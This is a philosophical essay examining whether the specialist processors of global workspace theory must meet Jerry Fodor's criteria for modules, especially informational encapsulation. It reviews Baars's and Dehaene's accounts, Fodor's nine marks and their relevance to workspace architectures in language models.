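# Fodor's Criteria for Mental Modules and the Specialists of Global Workspace Theory

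## The global workspace and the question about modules

Global workspace theory is an account of why some information in a mind is conscious while most is not. The psychologist Bernard Baars set it out at book length in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux have developed a version for the brain since 1998. According to the theory, the mind consists of many unconscious processors, each good at one kind of job, that share a single channel of small capacity called the global workspace. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and is broadcast, or made available to all the processors at once.

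Writers on the theory often call the processors "modules". In the philosophy of mind, that word has had a strict sense since Jerry Fodor published *The Modularity of Mind* in 1983. It requires, above all, that a module work without access to most of what the person knows. Whether the theory needs such processors has become a practical question, because researchers now build workspaces into language models and philosophers argue over whether these systems meet the theory's conditions. A more neutral word, which Baars also uses, is *specialist*, meaning any unconscious processor that sends information to the workspace or receives it from there, whether or not the processor can draw on the person's wider knowledge.

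### A name across the room

A person listening to a friend's story at a party can hear their name in a conversation they have not been following. *Global workspace theory of consciousness* (Baars, 2005) mentions this effect as a case of involuntary attention. The theory divides the effect into stages.

Before the man speaks, many specialists are already working in parallel, and the woman notices none of this work. Some separate the voices, some turn speech sounds into words, and others follow her friend's face or keep her upright. Some also deal with the conversation behind her, since a brain can process much that a person never notices. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) review experiments in which people doing a hard visual task failed to report a large black circle that stayed at the centre of their gaze for 700 milliseconds. When the unnoticed item was a word, it still influenced how people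 later completed words from their first letters.

The specialists' results then compete for the workspace, which the friend's story currently occupies. The outcome depends on the strength of the signal and on attention. In *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, from his lectures at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) calls a stimulus subliminal if it is too weak or too brief to get in, and preconscious if it is strong enough but lacks attention. The man's conversation was preconscious. Her name gets through because some attention systems automatically favour signals that matter to her. Baars lists the brain stem and emotional centres such as the amygdala among the areas that influence these systems.

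The name enters the workspace and briefly keeps out the friend's sentence, so she may have to ask him to repeat it. The brain version of the theory calls this step *ignition*, a sudden all-or-none burst of activity that sustains one content and shuts out the others. A similar loss occurs in the laboratory in the attentional blink, in which a person who consciously sees one stimulus often misses another that quickly follows it. *Global Workspace Dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy, 2013) estimates that a conscious moment holds one to four unrelated items.

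The workspace then broadcasts the name. Memory specialists can search for the owner of the voice, motor specialists can turn her head, and speech specialists can produce the remark that somebody is talking about her. No central controller has to work out beforehand which of them will be useful. Baars and colleagues compare the broadcast to a fire alarm, which goes to everybody because nobody can know in advance all the responders who will be needed. Each listener interprets the alarm according to local conditions. The same happens with a face. Areas on the underside of the visual brain identify it, the hippocampus is needed to recollect it later, and the amygdala may supply an emotional response, though on Baars's reading neither the hippocampus nor the amygdala seems to support conscious contents directly.

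The receiving specialists respond, and the workspace sends signals back that strengthen the activity of the specialists that supplied the content. This is called *top-down amplification*. In the woman's case, the specialists handling the man's voice become more active, and she starts to follow his conversation and attends less to her friend.

The best-known evidence for the broadcast stage comes from Dehaene's group, who compared visible words with words kept out of awareness by a second image shown immediately afterwards. Baars reports that the hidden words evoked activity only in the visual areas that recognise words, while the visible words evoked stronger activity there and much wider activity in parietal and prefrontal cortex. By his count, other studies had repeated the result more than a dozen times. A broadcast would produce this pattern, but we can infer little from it about how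 isolated the word areas are while they work, because activity in either an isolated specialist or an open one could stay local until the workspace picked up its output.

### A psychological version and a neuronal one

Baars (1988) presents a psychological version of the theory in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*. He collected pairs of comparable processes, one conscious and one not, and looked for an architecture that would produce the differences. Working out (9 × 325)/4 with every step conscious is slow, easily disturbed and prone to error, whereas people parse hundreds of sentences a day without noticing. But conscious processes can take on almost any content and relate it to almost any other, which no specialist can do alone. Baars accounts for both the limits and the range of conscious processes with a narrow channel that broadcasts to a very large number of specialists. He compares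 the channel to a town's television station, where routine business goes on without it and novel problems that need many people's cooperation are broadcast.

The idea of a global workspace comes partly from computer science. Allen Newell and his co-workers had shown that separate knowledge sources could solve problems together through a shared "blackboard", and Baars applied this idea to consciousness. He defines the workspace by its function and explicitly allows for systems that behave the same way with different "hardware". Baars and Franklin (2003) later reduced the theory to a few minimal assumptions: the brain is made of specialized networks, a fleeting memory sends its contents to many of them, and this memory can integrate inputs that compete or cooperate.

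Dehaene and Changeux's version, the global neuronal workspace, proposes that neurons with long-range connections do the broadcasting in the brain. These neurons are especially dense in prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. In their 1998 computer simulation, with Michel Kerszberg, such units were active while the network learned and carried out an effortful task and fell quiet as the task became routine. Dehaene and Naccache add that the workspace has no fixed border. The same circuit can contribute to conscious content at one time and work unconsciously at another, depending on whether amplification has mobilised it. A circuit with no link to the workspace can never contribute, however hard a person introspects. They suggest the brainstem circuits that control blood pressure as an example.

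Both versions are theories of which information is conscious. Philosophers distinguish *access consciousness*, the availability of a state for reasoning, speech and action, from *phenomenal consciousness*, the fact that there is something it is like to be in that state. Dehaene restricts his 2026 course to conscious access to content that a person can report. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, read the theory as also covering phenomenal consciousness, though they concede that its proponents are not always clear about this. Others, including Victor Lamme and Ned Block, suspect that people already experience what Dehaene labels preconscious but do not report it. This dispute is about what the architecture explains, and it does not affect the question of what the specialists must be like.

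### Two meanings of "module"

Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, describes a workspace that gathers information from "numerous non-conscious modules". Baars and Franklin require only "distributed specialized networks". Both phrases refer to the same components of the theory, but a reader familiar with Fodor will take Chalmers to be claiming far more. He probably was not, since the same paper also uses "modules" for the parts of an AI system that handle images, sounds or text, without implying that those parts are isolated.

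In the strict sense, a module is a *Fodor-module*, a system that has most of Fodor's nine marks to an appreciable degree. The most important mark is *informational encapsulation*, which means that the system can consult only its input and its own store while processing that input. In the loose sense, a module is a *functional module*, a system identified by its job and its partial independence, whether or not it is encapsulated. Suppose the woman at the party is certain that nobody there but her friend knows her. If the specialist that turns sounds into words is encapsulated, her certainty cannot affect its processing, and it still outputs her name. If it is only a functional module, her certainty might bias it towards a similar-sounding name. The stages of competition and broadcast are the same in both cases.

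Current writing on global workspace theory does not consistently call the specialists modules. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes the theory in terms of specialized processors and does not use the word "module". In his lecture slides, Dehaene introduces specialized processors, with face recognition and spatial orientation as examples, and immediately refers the reader to Fodor's book. A later slide describes consciousness as having evolved to "break this modularity".

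That slide gives the isolation of the specialists a role in the theory. Dehaene's illustration is a driver who suddenly realises that the fuel light is on. The car has the information too, but in today's machines one program can hold information that the others cannot use, and he regards this as typical of unconscious processing in people. Since the workspace is the remedy for this, the theory does seem to assume that specialists are separate in some way, but it is hard to say how separate they must be for a workspace to be worth having.

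### Texts, explanations and brains

The question of whether global workspace theory needs encapsulated processors could mean whether its texts describe them, whether its explanations depend on them, or whether brains have them, and the answers may differ.

The question about modules can be read as a question about what Baars, Dehaene and their colleagues wrote. Dehaene and Naccache, for instance, cite Fodor and mention encapsulation when they introduce the specialists. Reading can settle what an author said and sometimes what the author had in mind. It cannot show that the theory relies on that description, because a theorist may describe the specialists in the vocabulary of the day and never use the description again.

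A mark of modularity matters to the theory's explanations only if something the theory explains would go unexplained if the specialists lacked that mark. The explanation of the friend's lost sentence doesn't need the mark, because competition and a narrow channel account for the loss whatever goes on inside the specialists. A harder case is an experiment by Merikle, Joordens and Stolz (1995), which Dehaene and Naccache discuss. Subjects classified a coloured string as red or green just after seeing the word RED or GREEN. A mismatching word normally slows people down. When three quarters of the trials were mismatches, subjects exploited the pattern and became faster on mismatches than on matches, but only if they had consciously seen the word. According to the theory, an unseen word stays with a few specialists and never reaches the processes that set a strategy. This explanation requires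 the specialists to be separate from one another before the broadcast, since a specialist that already had access to all the others' results would gain nothing from it. Fodor's encapsulation is a stronger condition, which limits what a system may consult while it works.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini come closest to applying this test systematically. They keep a feature if it is central to explaining how a workspace helps a system solve certain problems, such as picking out important information or coordinating several processors on one task. They also use thought experiments, arguing that a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would be conscious of vastly more, so a workspace need not be small. By contrast, a 2023 list of conditions by Patrick Butlin and colleagues includes limited capacity. I find Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's intuition plausible, but it fits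 poorly with the theory's explanations of the attentional blink and of interference between conscious tasks, which both rely on limited capacity.

Their own final list still has representations competing through an information bottleneck. Its first item is a set of parallel processing modules, but no item requires these modules to be encapsulated.

For brains, the question is what human specialists are actually like. Human working memory holds a few items, the neurons that broadcast have long axons, and ignition follows a particular non-linear course. Some human specialists may also be encapsulated. Facts like these describe the one case that everybody agrees on, and the theory may depend on only some of them. For example, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that coherent action or efficient information processing requires the specific kind of ignition found in neurons.

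Only the question about explanations decides what an artificial system may lack. In the language model in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026), each fact-reading module searches only its own memory, but the broadcast enters every search, so information from one module can change what another retrieves next. These modules have private stores but are open to outside influence. Neither a 2001 paper's citation of Fodor nor the wiring of the human visual system can disqualify them. They fall short of the theory only if one of its explanations fails for specialists that are open in this way.

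Some would include more of the brain in the explanation and require, for example, a neural network that ignites much as the human one does. Verdicts on machines diverge in large part because people disagree about how fine a description to use. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) obtained ratings for current language models from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 under different assumptions, and they warn against reading that spread as an empirical range. But a finer description does not by itself add encapsulation to the list of requirements, and anyone who wants it there still has to name the explanation that uses it.

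If human specialists lack encapsulation and the human workspace still does everything global workspace theory attributes to it, then the theory does not require encapsulation. Finding that human specialists are encapsulated would not show that the theory requires it, because the theory might still work without it.

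## Fodor's nine marks of a module (1983)

Fodor reached his notion of a module by asking whether perception is more like a reflex or more like thinking. Most cognitive psychologists of the time likened it to thinking, with some reason, since the signals reaching the eye or ear contain less information than a person's perception does, and the perceiver has to infer the rest. Many then assumed that these inferences could use anything the person believes or wants. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, replied that perception can involve plenty of inference and still have no access to most of what the person believes.

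The blink is Fodor's example of a process with neither inference nor access to the person's beliefs. If an old friend jabs a finger close enough to a person's eyes, and fast enough, the person blinks even if they are certain the friend would never hurt them. A chess move, at the other extreme, depends on whether the player wants to win, what they know about the game, and what they believe about the opponent's beliefs. Fodor held that perception involves inference, as chess does, but like the blink runs largely without regard to the person's beliefs and wishes.

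In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) proposed that modular systems tend to share nine properties. He meant mainly the systems that turn sensory signals into hypotheses about the world, including what somebody has just said, and he denied that thinking itself is modular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised July 2025) lists the properties in his order: domain specificity, mandatory operation, limited central access, speed, informational encapsulation, shallow outputs, fixed neural architecture, characteristic patterns of breakdown, and a characteristic pace and sequence of development. Encapsulation is the most important and is supposed to explain several of the others.

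### Encapsulation

Fodor compares an encapsulated system, which can use only its input and its own stored information, to a special-purpose computer with a private database. The system that parses English sentences, for instance, contains a grammar of English. It works out what type of sentence the speaker meant to produce, using only that grammar and the sound of the utterance. The listener may know that the speaker is a habitual liar, or that the conversation is about football, but the parser cannot use these facts.

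Fodor's shortest argument that perception works like this comes from visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and is convinced they are equal, and wanting the illusion to disappear has no effect either. So at least some perceptual processes are unaffected by some of a person's beliefs and desires. Fodor thinks this makes ecological sense, since an animal that saw whatever it expected or hoped to see would soon die.

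Fodor presents a choice among three architectures, in which perception has access to none, some, or all of a person's background information. If perception draws inferences, it can't have access to none, because inferences need premises beyond the stimulus. The persistence of illusions counts against access to all of it.

This is a good argument, but it supports less than the definition of a module requires. It shows that some knowledge fails to reach perception, but not that perception is confined to a private store. The illusion would also persist for a visual system that consulted a few outside beliefs, say about the usual size of familiar objects, but had no access to what the ruler had shown. Fodor himself concludes from the illusion only that the share of a person's knowledge that affects how they see is "at most, less than all of it".

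Encapsulation also concerns only what information a system can consult at the time, not how the system developed. According to the encyclopedia entry, Segall, Campbell and Herskovits found in 1966 that Western adults are more susceptible to the Müller-Lyer illusion than adults elsewhere, and that adults in some hunter-gatherer groups in the Kalahari are nearly immune. Childhood surroundings therefore seem to influence how the visual system processes the figure. McCauley and Henrich use these findings to argue against the idea that vision is innate, but they concede that the findings do not establish that an adult's present beliefs can change what the adult sees. A visual system could adjust to its environment for years and still end up fully encapsulated.

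### What counts as input

The definition of encapsulation works only if a system's input differs from the information it consults while processing that input. Suppose the woman at the party mishears her name because her speech specialist draws on her certainty that only her friend there knows her. Someone could still call the specialist encapsulated by counting that certainty as part of its input, along with the sound. But by the same reasoning every system would be encapsulated, even one that went through everything she knows before settling on a word, and the term would no longer distinguish some systems from others.

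The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore does not count as input the information a system draws on while it operates. Fodor's 1985 wording has the same effect, because it limits the module to its database and a specification of the current sensory stimulation.

A similar problem arises with the store. If the speech specialist's private database contained everything the woman knows, the specialist could consult that database alone and still be completely open. Fodor rules this out by requiring that some information available to at least one other cognitive process be unavailable to the module. He also requires that the limit come from the architecture of the mind, so that it is relatively rigid and permanent. A system that had access to a belief but failed to use it once because time was short would not be encapsulated.

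The distinction between input and consulted information determines how to classify the signals that a global workspace sends to its specialists. If a broadcast prompts a specialist to start planning a movement, the broadcast is its input and does not violate encapsulation. But if a signal from the workspace reaches a specialist that is already processing a stimulus, and the signal's content changes the result, the specialist seems to have drawn on outside information. Fodor's reference to sensory stimulation does not cover the movement planner, because he was writing about perception, but the encyclopedia's rule applies to both cases. Under that rule, the classification depends on when the signal arrives and how the specialist uses it, so knowing that a signal came from the workspace is not enough to classify it.

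### Encapsulation and cognitive impenetrability

Discussions of perception often conflate encapsulation with what Zenon Pylyshyn called cognitive impenetrability. A system is cognitively impenetrable if information in a person's central memory, typically their beliefs and goals, has no direct influence on how it operates. An encapsulated system is also impenetrable, since beliefs and goals lie outside its input and its own store of information. But an impenetrable system may not be encapsulated, because it could still use information from another perceptual system.

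The usual illustration is the McGurk effect. When people watch a video of somebody saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", they hear "da". If a viewer knows about the dubbing and still hears "da", then this belief does not affect the system that produces the heard syllable, and the system is to that extent impenetrable. But if it is an auditory system, it has used information from vision, so it is not encapsulated.

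Defenders of Fodor can reply that speech perception may be a single system that takes both sounds and lip movements as its proper input. In that case, lip movements are no more outside information than sounds are, and the system may be encapsulated. Fodor allowed for this possibility in 1983. The reply is plausible for speech, because a listener who can see the speaker has two sources of evidence about the same thing. It works less well for the double flash illusion, in which people see one flash as two when two beeps accompany it, because there is no obvious single system that takes both flashes and beeps as its proper input.

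The McGurk effect shows that whether a system is encapsulated depends on where its boundary is drawn. Researchers can reach different answers from the same experiment, depending on whether they take the system to be hearing or speech. Impenetrability is easier to test, since researchers need only change what people believe or want and see whether the output changes. Philosophers still dispute how encapsulation and impenetrability are related.

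### The marks that encapsulation should explain

Mandatory operation means that a system starts when the right kind of stimulus appears and runs to completion whether or not the person wants it to. English speakers cannot hear English as mere noise, and nobody can see an arrangement of objects in space as flat patches of colour, however hard they try. Encapsulation can explain this, because a system with no access to the person's goals cannot be stopped by the goal of not running it.

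This explanation has two weak points. First, it depends only on the system's lack of access to the person's goals, which is a matter of impenetrability. A system that used information from the other senses but not the person's goals would be just as mandatory. Second, starting a process is different from informing it. A pocket calculator uses only its own circuits and the keys someone presses, yet it does nothing until someone presses them. In the same way, a specialist could be both encapsulated and under voluntary control if it started only when the workspace called it and then worked in complete isolation.

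Fodor uses "fast" to mean roughly half a second or less. One of his examples is speech shadowing, in which a person repeats speech aloud while hearing it. Good shadowers lag by about 250 milliseconds, or about one syllable, since ordinary speech runs at about four syllables a second. Fodor argues that the syllable is the smallest stretch of sound whose acoustic properties correspond at all reliably to units of language. In his visual example, people matched pictures, shown in rapid succession, to a description. They were right 70% of the time when each picture was visible for 125 milliseconds and 96% of the time at 167 milliseconds. The figures for the two tasks are not directly comparable, because the shadowing lag covers everything from hearing a syllable to saying it, while an exposure time does not include any processing that continues after the picture has gone.

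Encapsulation is thought to make a system faster by reducing the information it has to process. The parser, for example, can identify a noun without checking what the listener believes about football. But this is only a tendency, because, as Fodor insists, the complexity of a system's inferences is independent of its openness to outside beliefs. A chess program that uses only its own database and the position on the board may take an hour over a move, while a process that looks up one outside fact may lose hardly any time.

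Shallow outputs are the hardest of the nine marks to define. According to the encyclopedia entry, Fodor's discussion suggests that a shallow output takes little computation to produce and has fairly general content. Some writers, including Carruthers, have taken shallow outputs to involve no concepts, but Fodor allows that a system for recognising objects might deliver everyday concepts such as DOG and CHAIR. He excludes highly theoretical concepts such as PROTON because they are too specific and take too much computation.

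The reasoning from encapsulation is that specific conclusions usually take more computation, and a system with few premises can do less of it. Outlines and textures may be enough to classify something as a dog, but a person who attributes a track in a cloud chamber to a proton needs physics that the visual system presumably does not store. An automatic particle detector with the relevant physics in its program could identify protons without consulting anything else, so encapsulation keeps PROTON out of the visual system's outputs only if we also assume that evolution and early experience gave the system no physics.

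The encyclopedia claims only that the more encapsulated a system is, the more likely it is to be fast, need little computation and operate outside voluntary control. The reverse does not follow. Practice can also make a process fast and automatic, so experimenters who find these two marks in an unconscious process have not yet shown that it is encapsulated.

### The other five marks

A domain-specific system deals with a narrow range of subjects. Fodor measures domain specificity by the range of questions a system answers, and his candidates include colour perception, visual shape analysis, sentence parsing, face recognition and voice recognition. These domains are much narrower than whole senses such as sight or hearing, although according to the encyclopedia entry a whole sense might also be specific enough to qualify. Others measure domain specificity by the range of inputs that activate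 a system. The two measures can give different results, since a system that determined only whether something was approaching fast might accept evidence from sight, hearing and touch.

Limited central access restricts what comes out of a system, whereas encapsulation restricts what goes in. When people understand a sentence, their brains probably build a series of descriptions of its sounds, words and grammar, but they can report only the meaning. Either restriction can occur without the other. A program that consulted only its own files and printed every step would be encapsulated but fully accessible. A hunch that drew on everything a person knew, by a route they could not describe, would be inaccessible but unencapsulated. Limited central access has a peculiar position in a theory of consciousness because it is usually defined as a person's inability to be conscious of or report a system's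 intermediate steps. Global workspace theory's explanation for this inability is that the steps never enter the workspace.

Fixed neural architecture means that a system has its own place in the brain. On the strict reading, the system's circuitry must be fairly limited in extent, though it may be spread over several separate patches, and it must serve that system alone. Proposed examples are area V4 for colour, area MT for motion and the fusiform gyrus for faces. A circuit that contributes to several functions does not qualify, even if it is small and precisely located.

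A system with its own circuitry should also fail in its own characteristic ways. Brain damage can leave a person unable to recognise faces (prosopagnosia), or unable to see motion or colour, while the rest of their mind works normally. Language can break down selectively too, as in agrammatism, the loss of complex syntax. Researchers give the most weight to such cases when they come in opposite pairs, where one patient has lost ability A but kept B and another has lost B but kept A. Even then, as Butterfill (2007) points out in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, a module is usually only one of several possible explanations. He adds that face detection appears to involve at least three distinct brain regions, and that developmental disorders of face recognition produce very different patterns of impairment from those that follow damage to an adult brain.

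The last mark is a characteristic pace and order of development. Fodor thinks that modules mature according to an internal programme, which experience triggers without teaching the system its content. Language is the standard example. Children in all cultures tend to produce single words at about 12 months, abbreviated two- or three-word utterances at about 18 months, and complex grammar at about 24 months.

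### A cluster with weights

Fodor did not offer the nine marks as a definition, and he doubts that theoretical terms usually have definitions. He first introduces modules through five questions about the properties of a cognitive system. Going by the answers, a typical module is specific to one domain, is innate, is not built up from simpler processes, has dedicated neural circuitry, and does not share resources such as memory and attention with other systems. Each question can be answered "more or less", so modularity comes in degrees. When Fodor calls a system modular, he means modular "to some interesting extent".

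Encapsulation is missing from the five questions, and Fodor says there that what may be the most important aspect of modularity has yet to appear. Two years later he called encapsulation an essential property of modules, and in the same paragraph called the module a "cluster concept", one defined by properties that tend to occur together. These descriptions are in tension, because no single property is essential to a pure cluster. The encyclopedia reconciles them by giving the marks different weights, so that a module needs most of them and encapsulation is more or less indispensable.

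On that interpretation, reading could be modular even though children learn it through years of instruction, provided that it is encapsulated and has most of the other marks. It does have a characteristic form of breakdown in dyslexia. A system that had the other eight marks but could draw on everything the person believed would be a poor candidate. Fodor gives no threshold between these cases, so there may be no definite answer to whether a given specialist is a module, even when all the facts are known. Considering the marks one at a time is more useful. A theorist who describes unconscious specialists as fast and automatic has ascribed two marks to them, but has not yet said what information they can use.

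Later writers disagree about which of these properties matter most, as Butterfill documents. Scholl and Leslie treat encapsulation as the essence of a module, from which any other properties follow, while Sperber and Wilson deny that modules need to be encapsulated at all. Max Coltheart treats domain specificity as the key property, but Carruthers denies that every module has it. Butterfill thinks the dispute is about more than the word "module", because a list of properties cannot explain why they occur together, and researchers want an explanation when they say that some ability depends on a module.

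Butterfill takes his example from Ken Cheng's experiments with rats in the 1980s. Rats in a familiar setting can normally use both its geometry and its other features, but Cheng found that a disoriented rat uses only the geometry, even when geometry alone leaves two or more possible positions. Cheng proposed that the rat relies on a module that accepts only geometric information. Butterfill notes that later researchers have challenged the findings, but the example still illustrates his point. If "module" meant no more than "encapsulated process", Cheng's proposal would amount to the claim that disoriented rats use only geometry because they rely on a process that uses only geometry.

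The objection is a little too quick, because Fodor's definition requires the limit to come from the mind's architecture, which has consequences that an experiment could refute. For instance, a rat with such a module should keep ignoring the other features even when it is hungry or when they would lead it straight to food. But Butterfill is right that this leaves the limit unexplained, and encapsulation cannot be the ultimate explanation of a module's properties if it also needs explaining.

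Butterfill's own proposal is that modules carry out a special kind of process, computation in the narrow sense that Fodor once applied to all thinking. Such a process cannot respond to relations that depend on everything else the person believes. For example, whether a friend's absence from a conference is good evidence that she is ill depends on the person's other beliefs, since almost any further fact could overturn it. If Butterfill is correct, encapsulation follows from the way a system computes, so specialists that computed in this way would be encapsulated even if the workspace could have worked equally well with unencapsulated ones.

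## Baars's specialized processors (1988)

Baars published his theory five years after Fodor's 1983 book. He defines a specialized processor, or specialist, as a "relatively unitary, organized set of processes" that work together to serve a particular function, and he credits the idea to Fodor's book and to a 1976 work by the psychologist Paul Rozin. This definition describes a functional module and puts no limit on the information a specialist may use. Baars does not mention informational encapsulation in the section that introduces the specialists or in the chapter that builds the first model of the workspace on them.

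Baars still freely calls the specialists "modular." He means that a specialist's parts exchange a lot of information with one another and little with anything outside it, and that specialists can sit inside larger specialists. This is weaker than Fodor's sense, because a system that takes in very little from outside could still look up the one belief that matters to its task. Baars treats specialists as components of his architecture and warns that he will say little about how they work inside, so the book explains more about what the architecture requires of them.

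### From the blackboard to the workspace

Newman and Baars (1993) describe Newell's blackboard as a common memory where many small programs posted partial solutions to a problem. Baars imagines an auditorium of experts, each with a technical jargon that the others only partly follow, facing a problem that none of them can solve alone. Anyone with something to contribute tries to get it onto the blackboard, and anyone who understands it can add to it or object.

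Baars's worked example is Hearsay, a speech-recognition system of the 1970s. Researchers knew much about how sound waves represent English phonemes, but not enough to identify the right phoneme for every sound. Hearsay therefore divided the work among "knowledge sources", including acoustics, syntax and meaning, each of which wrote its hypotheses to the shared store and read the others'. It could understand almost 1,000 words from any male speaker using an ordinary microphone in a normally noisy room.

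Baars illustrates the exchange with the rhyme "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". Ordinary speech has no physical gaps between most words, so "I scream" and "ice cream" reach the specialists as the same string of sounds. The word specialist finds that the string could open with "ah", "I" or "ice". The syntax specialist rates "I" as most likely and predicts a verb, which "scream" supplies. It then predicts "at", receives "you" instead, and switches to looking for a series of short clauses. After "for", the sentence needs a noun phrase. The word specialist again finds "I", the syntax specialist rules it out as the object of "for", and the next candidate, "ice", fits.

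Each specialist in this example has a private store, such as a vocabulary or a grammar, that no other specialist searches. But the word specialist's last answer depends on a syntactic prediction that it received while still working on the sound. If information that a system draws on during its work does not count as input, the word specialist is not encapsulated. We can call it encapsulated only if we treat each exchange as a new job whose input is the current contents of the blackboard.

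The illustration also describes a conscious listener poorly. In Baars's first model, whatever is on the blackboard is conscious, yet nobody who hears the rhyme is aware of trying "I" in the last phrase and rejecting it. Baars calls the example slightly fanciful and says specialists might also exchange hypotheses through more direct channels. If they do, they inform one another without any broadcast and are less isolated than the auditorium suggests.

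Harpy, Hearsay's successor, did without the shared store. While working on Hearsay's acoustic component, the researchers found a way to track the bands of highest energy in the sound. This let the component solve problems for which it had needed help from syntax and meaning, and they built Harpy around the improved component. Baars compares this to a person learning a skill, who needs the workspace at first and later hardly at all. On this account, a workspace is worth using only while no single specialist knows enough to solve the problem alone. Hearsay's specialists met this condition even though they constantly read one another's results.

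### Efficiency, range and autonomy

Newman and Baars list four properties: specialists are highly efficient at their own tasks, operate automatically and relatively autonomously, are highly diverse, and together have an immense capacity. Baars's 1988 book adds that each specialist has a limited range and that specialists can work in parallel.

Efficiency is closest to Fodor's mark of speed. For Baars, an efficient specialist does its job faster than a person doing the same job consciously, with fewer errors and less interference from other tasks. For example, listeners can tell "bah" from "pah" by a difference of about 20 milliseconds in when the vocal cords start to vibrate, while the fastest conscious reaction takes about 100 milliseconds. Fodor gives a rough limit of half a second, but Baars's standard is comparative, so a specialist that took a minute to do an hour of conscious work would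 still meet Baars's standard.

Limited range corresponds to domain specificity. A syntax specialist is not much use for vision, and a motor specialist cannot do arithmetic. Baars argues for this largely from a general drawback of specialisation, which is that a method worked out for one routine problem is likely to be useless for others. He means a limited range of jobs. His bicycle-riding specialist has one job, but it draws on vision, balance, and control of the hands and feet, so it would not count as domain-specific if the measure were the kinds of input a system accepts.

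Relative autonomy is the property closest to encapsulation, and Baars's best evidence for it comes from experiments on ambiguous words. Subjects heard a fragment such as "They all rose", in which "rose" has to be a verb. They then saw either "stood" or "flower" and had to decide quickly whether it was an English word. If the context had already settled the meaning of "rose", subjects should have recognized "stood" faster than "flower". Several investigators found no such difference for the first few hundred milliseconds, and context had an effect only after that. Encapsulation predicts this result, although the result covers only one process for a fraction of a second.

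A few pages later, however, Baars describes specialists that consult one another. In "Old men and women are delightful", grammar alone cannot determine whether the women are old, so the syntax specialist has to consult the meaning specialist. Fodor could accept this if both were parts of a single language module, but Baars's meaning specialist contains the listener's knowledge of the world, which Fodor's parser cannot access.

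Slips of action are weaker evidence for encapsulation than they first appear. The psychologist James Reason collected one in which someone whose office door had been knocked on several times that morning picked up the ringing phone and bellowed "Come in". Baars infers that actions consist of separable units, because a whole unit ran smoothly in the wrong place. But he also says that a slip occurs when knowledge the person has fails to influence the action *in time*. A Fodor-module's access to information would be just as limited if the person had plenty of time.

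Baars also holds that specialists need consciousness to connect two unrelated events. He relies on an experiment by Dawson and Furedy (1976), in which a tone in background noise preceded a moderate electric shock. People normally learn the connection quickly, and their skin conductivity begins to rise as soon as they hear the tone. A second group received the same stimuli, but the experimenters told them that the study was about detecting the tone and that the shock only marked the start of a new trial. This group never learned the connection, however often the stimuli recurred.

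The experiment supports a limit on the new connections that specialists can make by themselves, but it does not bear on what a specialist can consult while doing a job it already does. If anything, it is evidence against cognitive impenetrability, because the subjects' beliefs about the shock determined whether their skin came to respond to the tone.

Baars and McGovern (1996), in *Cognitive views of consciousness*, use the stronger phrase "autonomous modules". Yet they also report that a word played to an ignored ear can affect how a person understands what the other ear hears. An unattended "money" makes people more likely to take "bank" in the financial sense, though the effect does not extend to the meaning of longer passages. Perhaps one specialist's unconscious result reached another without a broadcast. But both words may instead have passed through a single specialist for word meanings,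 with "money" still active in its store when "bank" arrived. In that case, the specialist could be fully encapsulated.

### What starts and stops a specialist

Baars describes specialists as unconscious and involuntary, which comes close to two of Fodor's criteria, limited central access and mandatory operation. The match on access is good, since few people know that the muscles that move the little finger are in the forearm, and most typists have to check their fingers to say which one types "g". But Baars does not think the limit is permanent, because parts of a skill can become conscious again when something disrupts it, such as an upside-down page.

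Baars cites Saul Sternberg's 1966 memory experiment as an example of mandatory operation. Subjects kept a few digits in mind and then judged whether a test digit was among them. Their reaction time depended on how many digits they held, not on where the matching digit was in the list. This suggests that the search continues to the end of the list even after it finds a match, whereas a deliberate search stops once it finds its target.

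Fodor's modules also start regardless of the person's wishes, whereas Baars thinks at least some specialists respond to goals. A person who wants to wiggle a finger can do so without knowing how. In biofeedback training, people hear a click whenever one motor unit (a muscle fibre with the neurons that serve it) fires. Baars and McGovern report that people can learn to control the click within 10 minutes, and that some could play drum rolls on the unit after about half an hour.

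Baars suggests that perhaps all specialists can become responsive to goals through such training. He gives extensive evidence, but it covers only particular brain regions and bodily functions, and he concedes that permanent changes in functions such as heart rate are unlikely. A specialist that starts on request does not meet Fodor's criterion of mandatory operation, though it may still be encapsulated, like the pocket calculator.

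### Properties of the whole collection

Parallel operation has no exact counterpart among the nine marks. It is closest to Fodor's early suggestion that modules do not share resources such as attention and memory with other systems. Baars claims only that specialists can work in parallel. A specialist that needs another's result has to wait, and, as he points out, specialists that influence one another as they work are not strictly parallel.

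Diversity and joint capacity are properties of the collection rather than of any one specialist, so Fodor's criteria don't cover them either. For Baars, diversity includes the possibility that specialists contradict each other. He borrows a puzzle from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, in which a man stands on a mountaintop and points at the sun at dawn and again at sunset. Asked where the two lines of his arm cross, most people, including many with a scientific education, say in the man. But he has moved with the turning earth, and the lines cross in the sun. People can hold both pictures of the sky for years, until a question like this makes the conflict conscious.

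The puzzle is good evidence that knowledge is fragmented. But the fragments are general beliefs about astronomy, which Fodor would assign to central thinking. Separate stores of knowledge can therefore exist where Fodor thinks there are no modules.

Baars does not require his specialists to have shallow outputs. They include specialists for planning, sentence meaning and speakers' intentions, and he describes them as intelligent in a reasonable sense of the word. He also does not require them to develop on an innate timetable, since he regards many of them as skills that practice has made unconscious.

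### Nested and regrouped processors

Baars cites the many small areas of the cortex with specific functions as evidence that specialists exist, but he does not require each specialist to have its own area. He notes that most functions lack discrete boundaries in the brain. Newman and Baars say that "specialized processor" refers to a principle of modular organisation that could take various physical forms, not to a single, anatomically defined circuit. They use the term this way because neuroscientists had not agreed on what counts as a local circuit in the cortex.

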